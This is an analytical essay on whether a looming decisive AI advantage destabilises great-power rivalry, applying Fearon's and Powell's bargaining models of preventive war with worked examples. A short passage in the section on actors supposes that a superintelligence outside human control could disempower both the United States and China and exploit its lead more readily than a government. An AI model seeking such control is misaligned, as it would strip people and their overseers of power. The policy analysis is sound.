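# Strategic stability when one AI actor gains a decisive advantage

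## What is a decisive AI advantage, and what makes a rivalry stable?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to secure the outcomes it wants against all its rivals and to keep that position. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) and international security use the term for what a state or company might gain by being first to build AI far more capable than people. Strategic stability, an older idea from the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War, is a condition in which no side gains by striking first or by rushing to build new weapons. If one side looks likely to win a race for very capable AI, its rivals may see reasons to act before the race is over, which may reduce stability.

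Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive tasks. Definitions vary, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets the bar at the most competent humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans across most cognitive tasks. An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress caused by AI systems improving their successors, and it is the main way a small lead might become a huge one. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes a group that automates AI research, gains a compounding lead, and then uses it to hamper its rivals' AI work while building an economic, industrial and eventually military advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), finds it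 plausible that a lead of only months could be decisive.

### How much counts as decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom first explicitly defined a "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology good enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be good enough today. It adds that domination may be much harder than destruction, since a ruler may have to be safe from every existing and future attack.

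Readers tested the definition against history in the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter. One suggested that the United States could have dominated the world with its first few atom bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing a large part of its territory and most of its manufacturing to Germany in 1941–42, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it. Neither commenter could prove the point, but the exchange shows that a country may be the only one with a weapon and still be far from a position that no rival can contest.

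In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use a stricter definition from a forthcoming work by Coates. A state has a decisive strategic advantage if it can get its way "across all levers of power" and sustain that position indefinitely. They also make explicit a condition implied by Bostrom's wording, that the leader must reduce the expected harm from retaliation to an acceptable level. Patell and Guest think this would require meeting a set of demanding technical conditions, and they report that Coates thinks sole possession of powerful AI is unlikely to meet them.

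A decisive advantage has to last, but the same paper applies this requirement a little loosely. Patell and Guest suggest that rivals might believe an American decisive advantage to be "only temporary", which by their own definition would make it less than decisive. Whether the lead lasts matters in practice to the losing side. A lead that lapses after five years could still do great damage, but a government that expects it to lapse has some reason to wait it out.

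### Dominance and monopoly

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of lead. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state project power widely and subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact. Its examples are a cyberweapon that suddenly and comprehensively destroys a country's critical infrastructure, electromagnetic pulse devices that disable electronics, and next-generation drones. A "strategic monopoly" would end the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the winner's mercy. That would take something like the ability to find every nuclear submarine and mobile launcher, or a missile defence that stops any missiles the victim has left. Whether AI could make nuclear forces this vulnerable is a separate technical dispute.

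Only the monopoly meets the strict definition, because nuclear deterrence is a key limit on what even a technologically very powerful state can impose on a weaker one, as Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) includes the same condition in its concept of a "decisive military advantage" and adds that the leap in capability must be very fast. If AI improved military power gradually, other states could keep up by building their own systems or see the danger in time to interfere.

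A nuclear-armed rival might lose markets, allies and regional wars under dominance and still be able to deter an invasion of its homeland, but under a monopoly its survival would depend on the winner's goodwill. The distinction matters much less to a country that has no nuclear weapons and no ally willing to use them on its behalf.

### Strategic stability

The standard text on strategic stability is the *Soviet-United States Joint Statement on Future Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Arms*, available from The American Presidency Project. It dates from June 1990, when Washington and Moscow were close to finishing START, their treaty to reduce long-range nuclear arms. Katzke and Futerman call the statement the only formal agreement on strategic stability to date. In it, the two governments pledged to seek agreements that "improve survivability, remove incentives for a nuclear first strike"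 and suitably balance offensive and defensive arms.

One of its more technical clauses, in which the sides promised to reduce the concentration of warheads on individual missiles, shows the reasoning. A missile with ten warheads is a tempting target because an attacker can destroy all ten by using one or two warheads on its silo, so its owner has a reason to fire it early. If the same ten warheads are on ten separate missiles, an attacker must use at least as many warheads as it destroys, and striking first no longer gives it an advantage. Defences can cause a similar problem, because a shield too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the weakened retaliation of a country that has just lost most of its missiles.

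Analysts usually divide strategic stability into two parts, though neither label appears in the 1990 text. Crisis stability means that in a confrontation neither side does better by striking first. Arms-race stability means that neither does better by rushing to build new weapons. The clauses on survivable forces and on warheads support crisis stability. The yearly exchange of information on planned changes in each arsenal supports arms-race stability, because a government that knows what its rival will field next year has less reason to arm against the worst case. The sides also promised measures against war started by accident, miscalculation, terrorism or an "unexpected technological breakthrough". A sudden lead in AI would fit the last category fairly well.

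*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* presents a thought experiment in which both kinds of stability fail at once. Suppose the United States had acquired a full force of intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarine. Washington would have been strongly tempted to strike before the Soviets diversified their forces, and Moscow would have been strongly tempted to strike before Washington did. The situation among today's nuclear powers is less acute, but their arms-race stability is not robust. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) describes the United States, China and Russia all upgrading their arsenals to close perceived gaps in their deterrents.

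### Strikes and threats

A second-strike capability is the ability to answer a first strike with unacceptable damage. A submarine on patrol, for example, can fire on the attacker's cities even after its home port is destroyed. When both sides have this capability, the result is mutual assured destruction, which *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes as a limit on great-power conflict since the late 1950s.

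*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the effect into a formula. Let π be the probability that a first strike destroys the rival's arsenal before it can retaliate, D the damage the attacker suffers if the strike fails, and I a cost the attacker pays either way. The strike breaks even when the prize is worth

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Take I as zero and D as 100. If the strike is 90% likely to succeed, a prize worth about 11 justifies it. At 10%, the prize would have to be worth 900, so a secure second strike makes waiting the sensible choice. The paper then argues that a race to AGI offers no such reason to wait, because the first to succeed would dominate the second in every domain. That conclusion assumes a monopoly. If the winner gained dominance only below the nuclear level, the loser would keep its second strike and the reason to wait would remain.

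Stability depends as much on what states believe about their forces as on the forces themselves. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that the more confidence nuclear-armed states have in their second-strike forces, the less likely they are to adopt AI in ways that speed up escalation.

A preventive attack is one that a state makes now because it expects its rival to be stronger later. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the United States seriously considered one in the early 1960s to cripple the Chinese nuclear programme. A pre-emptive attack is one that a state makes because it believes its rival is about to attack. The literature on AI often confuses the two. For example, Katzke and Futerman write of a "preemptive" attack on American data centres to stop the completion of a superintelligence, which would usually be called preventive.

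Deterrence discourages a rival from acting. A state deters by denial when it makes the act unlikely to succeed, for example by burying its missiles so deep that an attack would miss most of them. It deters by punishment when it threatens to respond with harm, such as retaliation against cities. The proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage has elements of both. Compellence uses threats to make a rival do something, such as shut down a data centre that is already running. It is usually considered harder than deterrence because the rival has to give way in public.

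Writers sometimes confuse deterrence, compellence and taking something by force. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had language models play the leaders of nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. In 28 turns in which a model used nuclear weapons and the opponent could still respond, the opponent de-escalated only four times. The paper concludes that nuclear escalation failed as deterrence but worked as compellence, because it gained territory. One could as easily read the figures as a failure of compellence, because an opponent that pulls back under threat is complying with a demand, whereas taking territory by force requires no compliance. In any case, 28 turns between chatbots are thin evidence about governments.

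### Who the actors are

Companies build the most advanced AI, yet most of this literature treats governments as the players. Patell and Guest give three reasons for this. First, governments can buy what companies make, as the US defence department's AI office did in 2025 with awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI that had a ceiling of $200 million. Second, governments may come to work much more closely with the companies. Third, a rival may assume a close link where little exists. According to a study that Patell and Guest quote, Chinese military researchers saw the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program had reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, as an extension of American state power.

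The winner might also be an AI system. IAPS notes that a superintelligence outside human control could disempower both the United States and China, which for China would be no better than an American victory. Such a system might be more willing than any government to exploit a decisive advantage. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom argues that many of the things that stop people from doing so would not stop a machine. One example is people's reluctance to bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it.

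Among states, the United States and China get nearly all the attention. Katzke and Futerman reason that superintelligence would require AI laboratories, data centres and chip plants on a scale that only well-resourced states control, which puts the United States and its allies in front and leaves China as the possible competitor. Politics has reinforced this focus. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", although they also judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Focusing on these two contenders can obscure the risk that a state outside the race might attack the leader. Russia is rarely counted among the likely winners, but Katzke and Futerman include it among the nuclear-armed states that might see an American project as a threat to their existence.

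### Four beliefs about the winner

"Uncertainty about the winner" can refer to several different things. Patell and Guest list three doubts that a rival of the United States might have, about whether a decisive advantage is technically possible, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use one to threaten the rival's survival. Timing deserves a place beside them, which makes four beliefs:

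1. Whether a decisive advantage is possible. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* stresses that technical capability rarely translates cleanly into strategic advantage, so even a clear lead in AI might not bring one.
2. Who will get it. This is the belief that talk of "winning the race" usually has in view.
3. When. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* contrasts AI with the first Soviet atomic test, which American and British weather aircraft could detect from radioactive samples in the air. A rival's approach to superintelligence may leave no such trace. For Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the worry is about the moment when the United States or China thinks the other is on the verge.
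4. What the winner would do with it. Restraint, in this context, is a leader's credible commitment not to threaten its rivals' survival even if it could.

A government can be certain that its rival would be the one to gain a decisive AI advantage, yet unsure whether such an advantage is possible or whether the rival would then threaten its survival. If it sees a 50% chance that the advantage is possible and a 30% chance that a rival who had it would threaten its survival, it rates the danger to itself at 15%.

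### Two claims about certainty

One view is that certainty about the winner provokes attack. A state that is sure it will lose foresees a power shift, meaning a change in what each side could expect to gain from a war, and may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. The leading state could promise to behave well afterwards, but this raises a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later have both the power and the motive to break it. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, considers the problem particularly severe for advanced AI, because the first country to build superintelligence may also gain a decisive advantage. On this view, some doubt about the outcome prevents war. Katzke and Futerman name a rival's belief that it can still win as one of the few conditions under which a race would not carry a significant risk of great-power war.

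The opposing view is that uncertainty is the greater danger, because it leads to miscalculation. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting", so two sides might go to war each believing that its chances are good. Delaney writes that a settlement also becomes harder to reach when the parties lack common knowledge of their relative strength. The political scientist Sarah Kreps goes further, proposing in a subtitle that faster development of AGI could enhance strategic stability. Her piece appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a Perry World House collection commissioned with the RAND Corporation. The contributors did not settle the matter among themselves. According to Perry World House's summary, they contend with whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the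 race itself.

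## Why might a rival attack once it knows it will lose?

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that can foresee how a war between them would probably end could both do better by settling on roughly those terms in advance. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, called this waste the central puzzle about war. Anyone who holds that certainty about the winner of an AI race provokes attack has to explain why a state that knows it will lose would attack when it could, in principle, accept compensation for losing.

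### The bargain that should exist

In Fearon's example, two players must divide $100. They can instead fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each player, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than that. In general, suppose that state A would win a war with probability p, and that whoever won, the war would inflict losses of a on A and b on its rival, measured as fractions of what is at stake. Both states would then rather accept any settlement that gives A a share between p − a and p + b than fight. This range is a + b wide, so it disappears only if war inflicts no losses on either state. Baliga and Sjostrom quote an earlier version of the idea from Brito and Intriligator, who observed in 1985 that both sides would gain if the expected loser compensated the expected victor.

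Many familiar explanations of war fail this test, including the usual one about decline. Fearon argues that the prospect of being weaker later does not by itself make it rational to fight now. The rising state wants to avoid an attack while it is still weak, so it has good reason to offer concessions now and more later. He finds that two explanations pass. Leaders may have private information about their strength or resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it, or they may face a commitment problem. Only the commitment problem can explain war between states that agree on who will win.

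Lasting dominance is an indivisible prize, because two states cannot both have it. Fearon allowed that such a prize could lead rational states to war, though he doubted that many disputes are really like this. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that the obstacle to peace is still a commitment problem. War over an indivisible prize is a lottery that destroys part of the prize, so both states would do better to draw lots at the same odds. They cannot rely on a draw, though, because the loser may refuse to accept the result.

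### A promise that cannot bind

Fearon models preventive war as follows. State A's chance of winning a war is p₁ today and will rise to p₂ tomorrow, where it will stay. Tomorrow A will demand as much as its new strength allows. Today it can offer B everything in dispute, but only for today. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that both states give to each period relative to the one before, and let c be B's cost of war. B attacks today if

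δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Both states would prefer a deal in which A kept its later demands modest, but they know that A's guarantee would be worthless once A was dominant, as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains.

In this model, B attacks even though, and partly because, the two states agree about their relative strength. Fearon writes that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept after its rival has grown stronger, so B can have a reason to attack without expecting an invasion. A need not have bad intentions either, because B's distrust comes from the temptation that A's new strength will create. A government losing an AI race could therefore have a reason to attack even if it thought well of its rival's present leaders.

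Powell gave the mechanism a more general form. Two sides share a flow of benefits worth one unit per period, and the whole flow is worth V today. Either side can use force at any time to lock in an expected share of what remains, at the price of destroying some of it. Let R(t) be what the rising side could lock in at time t and F(t) what the falling side could. To prevent an attack, the rising side must offer at least F(t). It can hand over everything available today. From tomorrow onwards it can credibly promise only V − R(t+1), because nobody would believe that it would settle for less than it could take. The falling side therefore attacks if

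F(t) > 1 + δ[V − R(t+1)]

and, since V equals 1 + δV, this rearranges to

δR(t+1) − R(t) > V − [R(t) + F(t)]

The left side of the inequality is the power shift from one period to the next, and the right side is the bargaining surplus. The surplus is what the two actors have to share minus the sum of what each could secure by force, which equals what a war would waste. War follows when the power shift is larger than the surplus, even if both actors know everything about each other.

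The two models differ in how large the shift in power must be to cause an attack. In Fearon's formula, the right side shrinks towards zero as δ approaches 1, so very patient states would fight over almost any adverse shift. This is because he treats war as a one-time loss and weighs it against an endless future. In Powell's model, war destroys a fraction d of everything that comes after it. For patient states, his condition becomes Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the increase in the rising side's chance of winning a war. If that chance goes from 50% to 100%, Δ is 0.5, and the falling side attacks only if war would destroy less than a third of everything that comes after it.

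Powell also applies the condition to pre-emptive attack. A state that negotiates when it could have struck first gives its rival the advantage of striking first, which itself shifts power. He also criticizes theorists of war more broadly for having concentrated on states' lack of information, when a state sometimes fights because it has learned more. He notes that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it became more certain of what Hitler wanted.

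### A race for the whole future

Some simple numbers show how this might work in a technology race. They are an illustration, not an estimate.

Two states, A and B, dispute a present worth 100 and a future worth 900. A war today would give each side an even chance of taking the whole 1,000, at a cost of C to each, so war is worth 500 − C to either side. If they stay at peace, they can divide the present as they like, and the winner of the race then takes the whole future. A wins the race with probability π.

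The most that A can offer today is the whole of the present. B would then have 100 plus its chance of winning the future, and it would still prefer war if

500 − C > 100 + 900(1 − π), or π > (500 + C)/900

By the same reasoning, when π < (400 − C)/900, A prefers war even if B gives it all of the present. Between these limits, some division of the present keeps both at peace.

| Cost of war to each side (C) | A prefers war if π is below | B prefers war if π is above |
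|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 200 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 400 or more | never | never |

B's limit is Powell's condition without discounting. A expects 900π if the race goes ahead and could secure 500 − C by fighting today, so the power shift is 900π − (500 − C). The surplus is 2C, which is what the two sides together save by not fighting. If π is 0.9 and C is 10, the power shift is 320 and the surplus is only 20.

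The middle of the range is peaceful because the race there is close to Powell's lottery. It gives each side about the same odds as a war would, without the losses of fighting. If the odds differ slightly, the two sides can easily make up the difference when they divide the present benefits. At π = 0.55 and C = 10, for example, B will keep the peace if it receives at least 85 of the 100 available.

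When π is near 0 or 1, peace would require the likely loser to give up an even chance at everything for a slim one, and the present is worth too little to make up the difference. At π = 0.9, B can get at most 190 from peace, compared with 490 from war. In theory, A could hand over the present and promise B 333 of the 900 if A wins. A could then expect 510 and B 490, so A would do better than in war and B would do no worse. But most of the payment would be due after A had won, when B could no longer fight for it.

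### What carries the result

Whether a rival attacks depends largely on how decisive the prize is. In Powell's version, a state that has fallen behind can still inflict heavy losses in a war, so the stronger side has to leave it something. Starting from even odds, the prospect of a war that would destroy a third of the total is enough to keep the peace. In the example, the loser of the race can't threaten the winner with such losses, and peace is possible at every value of π only if the two sides would together lose at least 800 of the 1,000 at stake in a war. A loser that kept a secure second-strike capability would be closer to Powell's case.

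Speed also matters, because it determines how much the leader can hand over before the race ends. If the present were worth 300 and the future 700, a war that cost each side 200 would be enough to prevent attack at any π, compared with 400 under the original figures. If the present and the future were worth 500 each, B could never gain more by fighting than by accepting the whole present. This assumes that B would not take what it was given and attack later anyway, but B, like the leader, cannot bind itself to keep such a promise. Debs and Monteiro have studied which real power shifts are large and fast enough to be dangerous.

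The example also gives B an even chance in a war today. If B were weaker and had only a 10% chance, a war would be worth 100 − C to it, which is less than the present alone, and B would accept that offer however poor its chances in the race. A state that knows it will lose the race therefore has reason to attack only if it also expects to do much better in a war now than in the race. The most likely attacker is a state that is militarily strong today but well behind in AI.

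The assumption that one war settles everything is less realistic. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) criticise the theory of commitment problems because it does not explain how fighting removes the problem, unless one side is destroyed. If an attack on A's data centres returned the race to even odds, and the race then ended at those odds, the attack would be worth about as much to B as the war in the example. But A could rebuild and pull ahead again, and B would face the same choice a few years later, having already incurred C once. An attack that only delays A is worth less to B, so B would need a stronger reason to launch it.

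Finally, the calculation treats each state as one decision-maker. Powell shows that this assumption can hide a motive for war inside a government. If victory would improve a ruling faction's chance of staying in power, the faction may prefer a larger share of a smaller total, even when each state as a whole would be better off with the status quo. Internal politics could therefore make an attack more likely than the calculation implies, or less likely if leaders expected to lose office after a defeat.

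### Three exceptions

Katzke and Futerman make a version of this argument about AI. People who want the United States to race for superintelligence assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and put their survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept these premises for the sake of argument and reason that a rival might then risk war to stop an American project. They also cite a war game about such a race in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is modest support, because players in a game risk nothing, but it does show that people can arrive at this reasoning without reading Powell.

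Katzke and Futerman argue that a state can race without a significant risk of great-power war only if its rivals don't know what is at stake, it keeps its progress secret, or its rivals believe they can win.

Katzke and Futerman quickly dismiss the possibility that rivals have not noticed the importance of superintelligence. Such rivals would not be racing to build it, so the United States would have no need to race them. This holds for a government that acts only out of fear, but a government that wanted dominance for its own sake, or a company that wanted the profits, could have good reason to race against unaware rivals. The rivals would also have to remain unaware until superintelligence was built, and American advocates of racing are making that less likely. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on using AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal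 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

Doubt may be more realistic than either ignorance or certainty. Suppose B is sure A will win the race but sees only an even chance that the prize will prove decisive, and expects half the future if it does not. Peace in which B gets all of the present is then worth 325 to B. B would prefer that to a war that costs it 200, which is worth 300 to B, but not to a war that costs it 10, which is worth 490. Patell and Guest similarly expect that reducing a rival's fear may be enough to keep it below the threshold for war, even if some fear remains.

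Secrecy looks harder. Katzke and Futerman list energy use, infrastructure, supply chains and researchers' movements as signs that a rival could watch, and they note that the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, leaked to the Soviet Union. But according to *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, outsiders can estimate a data centre's capacity from satellite images but have far more trouble finding out what it runs or how capable the resulting AI is. A rival could therefore know that a large project exists without knowing how close it is to success. This uncertainty helps the leader only if the rival underestimates its progress, and the rival may just as easily assume the worst.

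Good security can give rivals a reason to attack. Rivals that can keep up by stealing the leader's work have less reason to attack, but they may turn to force if security prevents the theft. In the example, theft moves π back towards the peaceful middle. Katzke and Futerman present this tradeoff as a dilemma for an American project, and add that the strictest security would probably concentrate the work in fewer places, making it easier to destroy in one attack.

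The numbers best support the third exception. B keeps the peace as long as it thinks its chance of winning the race is at least (400 − C)/900. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race would have to be dangerously close, with almost everything devoted to speed and no margin left for safety. That follows if war would do B little harm, since B needs a 43% chance when C is 10. But B needs only a 22% chance when C is 200, so a fairly clear leader could still be safe from attack.

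The two sides can disagree about their odds in the race and still remain at peace. If A and B each believed they had a 90% chance of winning it, neither would have a motive to stop it by force. Overconfidence about war, however, can prevent a peaceful settlement. In Fearon's $100 example, two players who are both sure of winning the fight each value it at $80, so no division of the money can satisfy both. A government that is proud of both its scientists and its generals may be overconfident about both the race and a war.

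Katzke and Futerman do not pursue one problem with relying on a close race, which is that the odds do not stay at 50%. By the end of the race, π is either 0 or 1. If the likely winner becomes clear while the loser can still fight, the close race has only postponed the danger. The third exception gives lasting protection only if the outcome stays in doubt until it is too late to attack, for example because the last step is sudden or because nobody outside the winning laboratory can see it coming.

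### What could restore a bargain

The strongest reason to doubt that a rival certain to lose will attack is that war may be too costly. When C reaches 400 in the example, B would rather accept certain defeat in the race, and keep what it has in the meantime, than take an even chance in war. The fighting itself would not have to cost that much if it could escalate. Suppose B could attack for a direct cost of 10, with a 10% chance of escalation into a nuclear exchange that cost it 4,000. Its expected cost would be 410, so it would hold back.

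Katzke and Futerman answer that an attacker might expect to keep the conflict limited. It could use cyberattacks or conventional weapons, and it might prefer an uncertain risk of American nuclear retaliation to the permanent loss of its security. In terms of the example, they think a government might believe C is low. Such a government might also value the future at much more than 900 if it believed its survival was at stake, and C would then have to be proportionally higher to deter it. Patell and Guest also accept that rivals could see nuclear war as a risk worth taking. They report that writers disagree dramatically about how likely preventive conflict is, with *Superintelligence Strategy* at the high end and Burdette and colleagues at the low end. Much of this disagreement could come from different guesses about C.

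Sharing the gains is the other obvious remedy. If B were certain to lose the race but guaranteed 22% of the future, it would be as well off as with a 22% chance of taking everything, and it would not fight a war in which it would lose 200. If the loss from war were only 10, it would need 43%. These are large shares, but superintelligence might produce so much wealth that the winner could easily afford them. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* calls such an arrangement very attractive compared with the risk of nuclear war, but says a rival may not believe in it. States usually keep their agreements partly because other states can punish them for cheating, and a state with a decisive strategic advantage would by definition be beyond such punishment. Sharing therefore solves the problem only if the winner can bind itself before it wins, which is the purpose of the signals of restraint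 that Patell and Guest study.

A rising state could get round this problem by giving up some power instead of making promises. Fearon notes that such a state can have an incentive to limit its own new strength or transfer some of it. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way: a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. A leader in AI could do something similar with chips or access to its models. In the example, with π at 0.9 and C at 10, A would do better by lowering its own chance to 0.56 and handing over the present benefits, which would leave it with 504, than by fighting a war, which would leave it with 490. But a government seems unlikely to give away most of its lead because of such a calculation, especially when it could hope that the attack would never come.

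How power changes hands also matters. Powell discusses an earlier result of Fearon's about states that bargain over territory that gives them military strength. These states never fight as long as small concessions cause only small changes in power. A sudden shift in power, such as from the loss of a mountain pass, can lead to war, although Powell finds that the shift has to be fairly large if war destroys a lasting part of what is at stake. A leader can supply chips in instalments and stop if the other side misbehaves, but if it hands over a copy of its best model, it transfers a great deal of capability at once and cannot take the copy back.

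Katzke and Futerman prefer a bargain in which nobody builds superintelligence, so the power shift never happens. They describe the choice as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side would rather hold back if it believes the other will. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. By these figures, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so even very imperfect inspections could be useful.

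The weak point is the payoff of 2 for racing alone. Katzke and Futerman set it low because they expect a lone racer to risk war, loss of control over its AI and the ruin of its own political system. A government that took those dangers less seriously might value racing alone at more than 10, and would race even against a rival it trusted completely.

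## When is not knowing who will win the greater danger?

In Fearon's and Powell's models of preventive war, states fight even though they know everything about each other. Real governments disagree about who would win a war, and often they cannot tell what a rival is building. Either kind of ignorance can cause a war that full knowledge would have prevented. In the example of the technology race, by contrast, the doubt that kept the peace was about who would win the race.

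### Two sides that both expect to win

Mutual optimism means that both sides expect to do so well in a war that their estimates cannot both be right. Let war again cost states A and B the fractions a and b of what is at stake, but let each have its own estimate of its chance of winning, p_A and p_B. A settlement can satisfy both only if

p_A + p_B ≤ 1 + a + b

If the two sides agree about the odds, their chances of winning add up to 100%, and there is always a division of the stake that both prefer to war. Now suppose A thinks it has a 70% chance and B thinks it has a 60% chance, for a total of 130%. If war would do each side damage worth 10% of the stake, A insists on at least 60% of the stake and B on at least 50%, so no division satisfies both. If the damage would be 20% each, they insist on 50% and 40%, and they can settle despite their disagreement. Optimism leads to war only when the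 total exceeds 100% by more than the combined damage, so it is a more plausible cause of a limited war than of a nuclear one.

The two governments could in principle compare what they know. Fearon argues that they don't because each has an incentive to mislead the other. A weak state gains by claiming to be strong, and a strong one may have to hide the source of its strength to keep it. The need for secrecy is acute with cyberweapons, because a government that could disable a rival's air defences with a cyberattack cannot prove it without showing the rival which flaw to repair. The rival therefore keeps overestimating its chances of winning and refuses demands it would accept if it knew more.

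Poor judgement can have the same effect as secrecy. Schub argues in *Are You Certain?* that certainty makes peace more likely when the available information justifies it, but that leaders and advisers often claim more precision than their information supports. He expects this error to be most common when governments exclude diplomatic officials from the assessment and when leaders have no combat experience. In those conditions, greater certainty can make war more likely. A government that is wrongly certain it is losing an AI race has the same motive to attack as one that is right, so a war that seems to result from certainty may instead result from a bad estimate.

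### Striking on suspicion

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) starts from the observation that most large and rapid power shifts come from military investments. Theorists had concentrated on shifts that come from economic growth, which a government cannot simply choose. The difference matters because a threat can discourage a government from investing in its military.

A simplified game between a builder and a watcher illustrates the reasoning. The builder may be developing a new weapon, which the watcher fears. The game leaves out bargaining over other issues, and its numbers are only illustrative.

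1. The builder decides whether to invest in the weapon, at a cost of k.
2. If the builder invests, the watcher finds out with probability s. The watcher never gets a false alarm.
3. The watcher decides whether to attack. An attack costs the watcher c, costs the builder L, and ends any programme.
4. If the builder has invested and the watcher has not attacked, power shifts. The builder gains g and the watcher loses g.

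The watcher will attack a programme it is sure of if

g > c

that is, if the power shift would cost it more than the war would. Suppose first that the watcher sees everything. If g is greater than c, the builder knows that investing would bring an attack, so it does not invest, and the watcher has nothing to attack. If g is less than c, the watcher lets the programme go ahead. There is no war in either case. Debs and Monteiro reach the same result: when the decision to invest is perfectly transparent, the threat of preventive war deters large and rapid power shifts, and peace holds.

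The result changes if the watcher might miss the programme, because the builder may then hope to finish the weapon before the watcher can act. Suppose g is 100, k is 35, L is 50 and c is 20, and the watcher has only a 20% chance of detecting the programme. If the watcher attacked only when it had proof, the builder could expect to gain 35 by investing, so it would be tempted to invest. The watcher knows this, so finding nothing cannot reassure it. But the builder cannot always invest either, because a watcher that expected this would always attack.

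In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour, both have to be unpredictable. The builder invests about 24% of the time, and a watcher that has found nothing attacks half the time. Without proof, the watcher breaks even on an attack when it puts the probability of a programme at c/g, which is 20% here. It holds that belief in equilibrium, so four out of five attacks made without proof hit a builder that has no programme. Such mistakes are more common when an attack does less harm to the watcher. If that harm were only 5, they would make up 95% of attacks made without proof.

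Debs and Monteiro similarly conclude that states may strike "even without conclusive evidence of militarization". The United States, for example, invaded Iraq in 2003 partly over a weapons programme that turned out not to exist.

An innocent builder gains nothing by protesting its innocence, since a guilty one would say the same. It can, however, let the watcher see more. In this game the temptation to invest disappears once the chance of detection reaches

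s = (g − k) / (g + L)

which is 43% with these numbers. Inspectors who would miss more than half of all secret programmes could therefore still prevent the war, as long as the builder believed that an attack would follow if they found one.

### Suspicion that grows with silence

A government that has found nothing rarely decides at random whether to go to war. In *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, Coe (2012) questions whether states randomise as models of this kind require. He presents an alternative, developed with Muhammet Bas, in which the uncertainty comes from luck in research. The published version is Bas and Coe (2016), *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*.

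In their model the builder must pass through two stages to get a nuclear weapon, which the watcher already has. In each period of work, it has a probability ε of completing the first stage. Once it has done so, it has a probability λ of completing the second. The watcher sometimes learns which stage the builder has reached and otherwise learns nothing. When it knows that the first stage is complete, and the two sides have no agreement to stop the programme, it attacks if

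[δλ / (1 − δ)] × [(p − pₙ) − (c_W + c_B)] > 1 − (p − c_W)

Here p is the watcher's chance of winning a war today, and pₙ is its chance once the builder has the weapon. The costs of war to the watcher and the builder are c_W and c_B in each period, and δ weights the next period as in Fearon's model. The left side of the inequality is the future loss from letting the programme continue, minus the costs of war that peace would save. It grows with λ, because a faster programme brings the loss closer. The right side is what the watcher gives up by fighting now instead of taking all the disputed benefits for the time being.

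For example, suppose the watcher's chance of winning falls from 80% to 40% once the builder has the weapon, war costs each side 0.1 per period, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. The watcher then attacks if λ, the chance that the builder gets the weapon in any given period, is greater than one in six. It would tolerate the same power shift if it expected the programme to take longer.

War can also start without any discovery. Each period without news is another chance for the builder to have completed the first stage unseen. The formula in Bas and Coe's appendix gives the watcher's belief that this has happened, shown here for λ = 0.2 and two values of ε.

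| Periods without news | Belief if ε = 0.1 | Belief if ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 17% |
| 5 | 26% | 50% |
| 10 | 36% | 67% |
| Very many | approaches 44% | approaches 100% |

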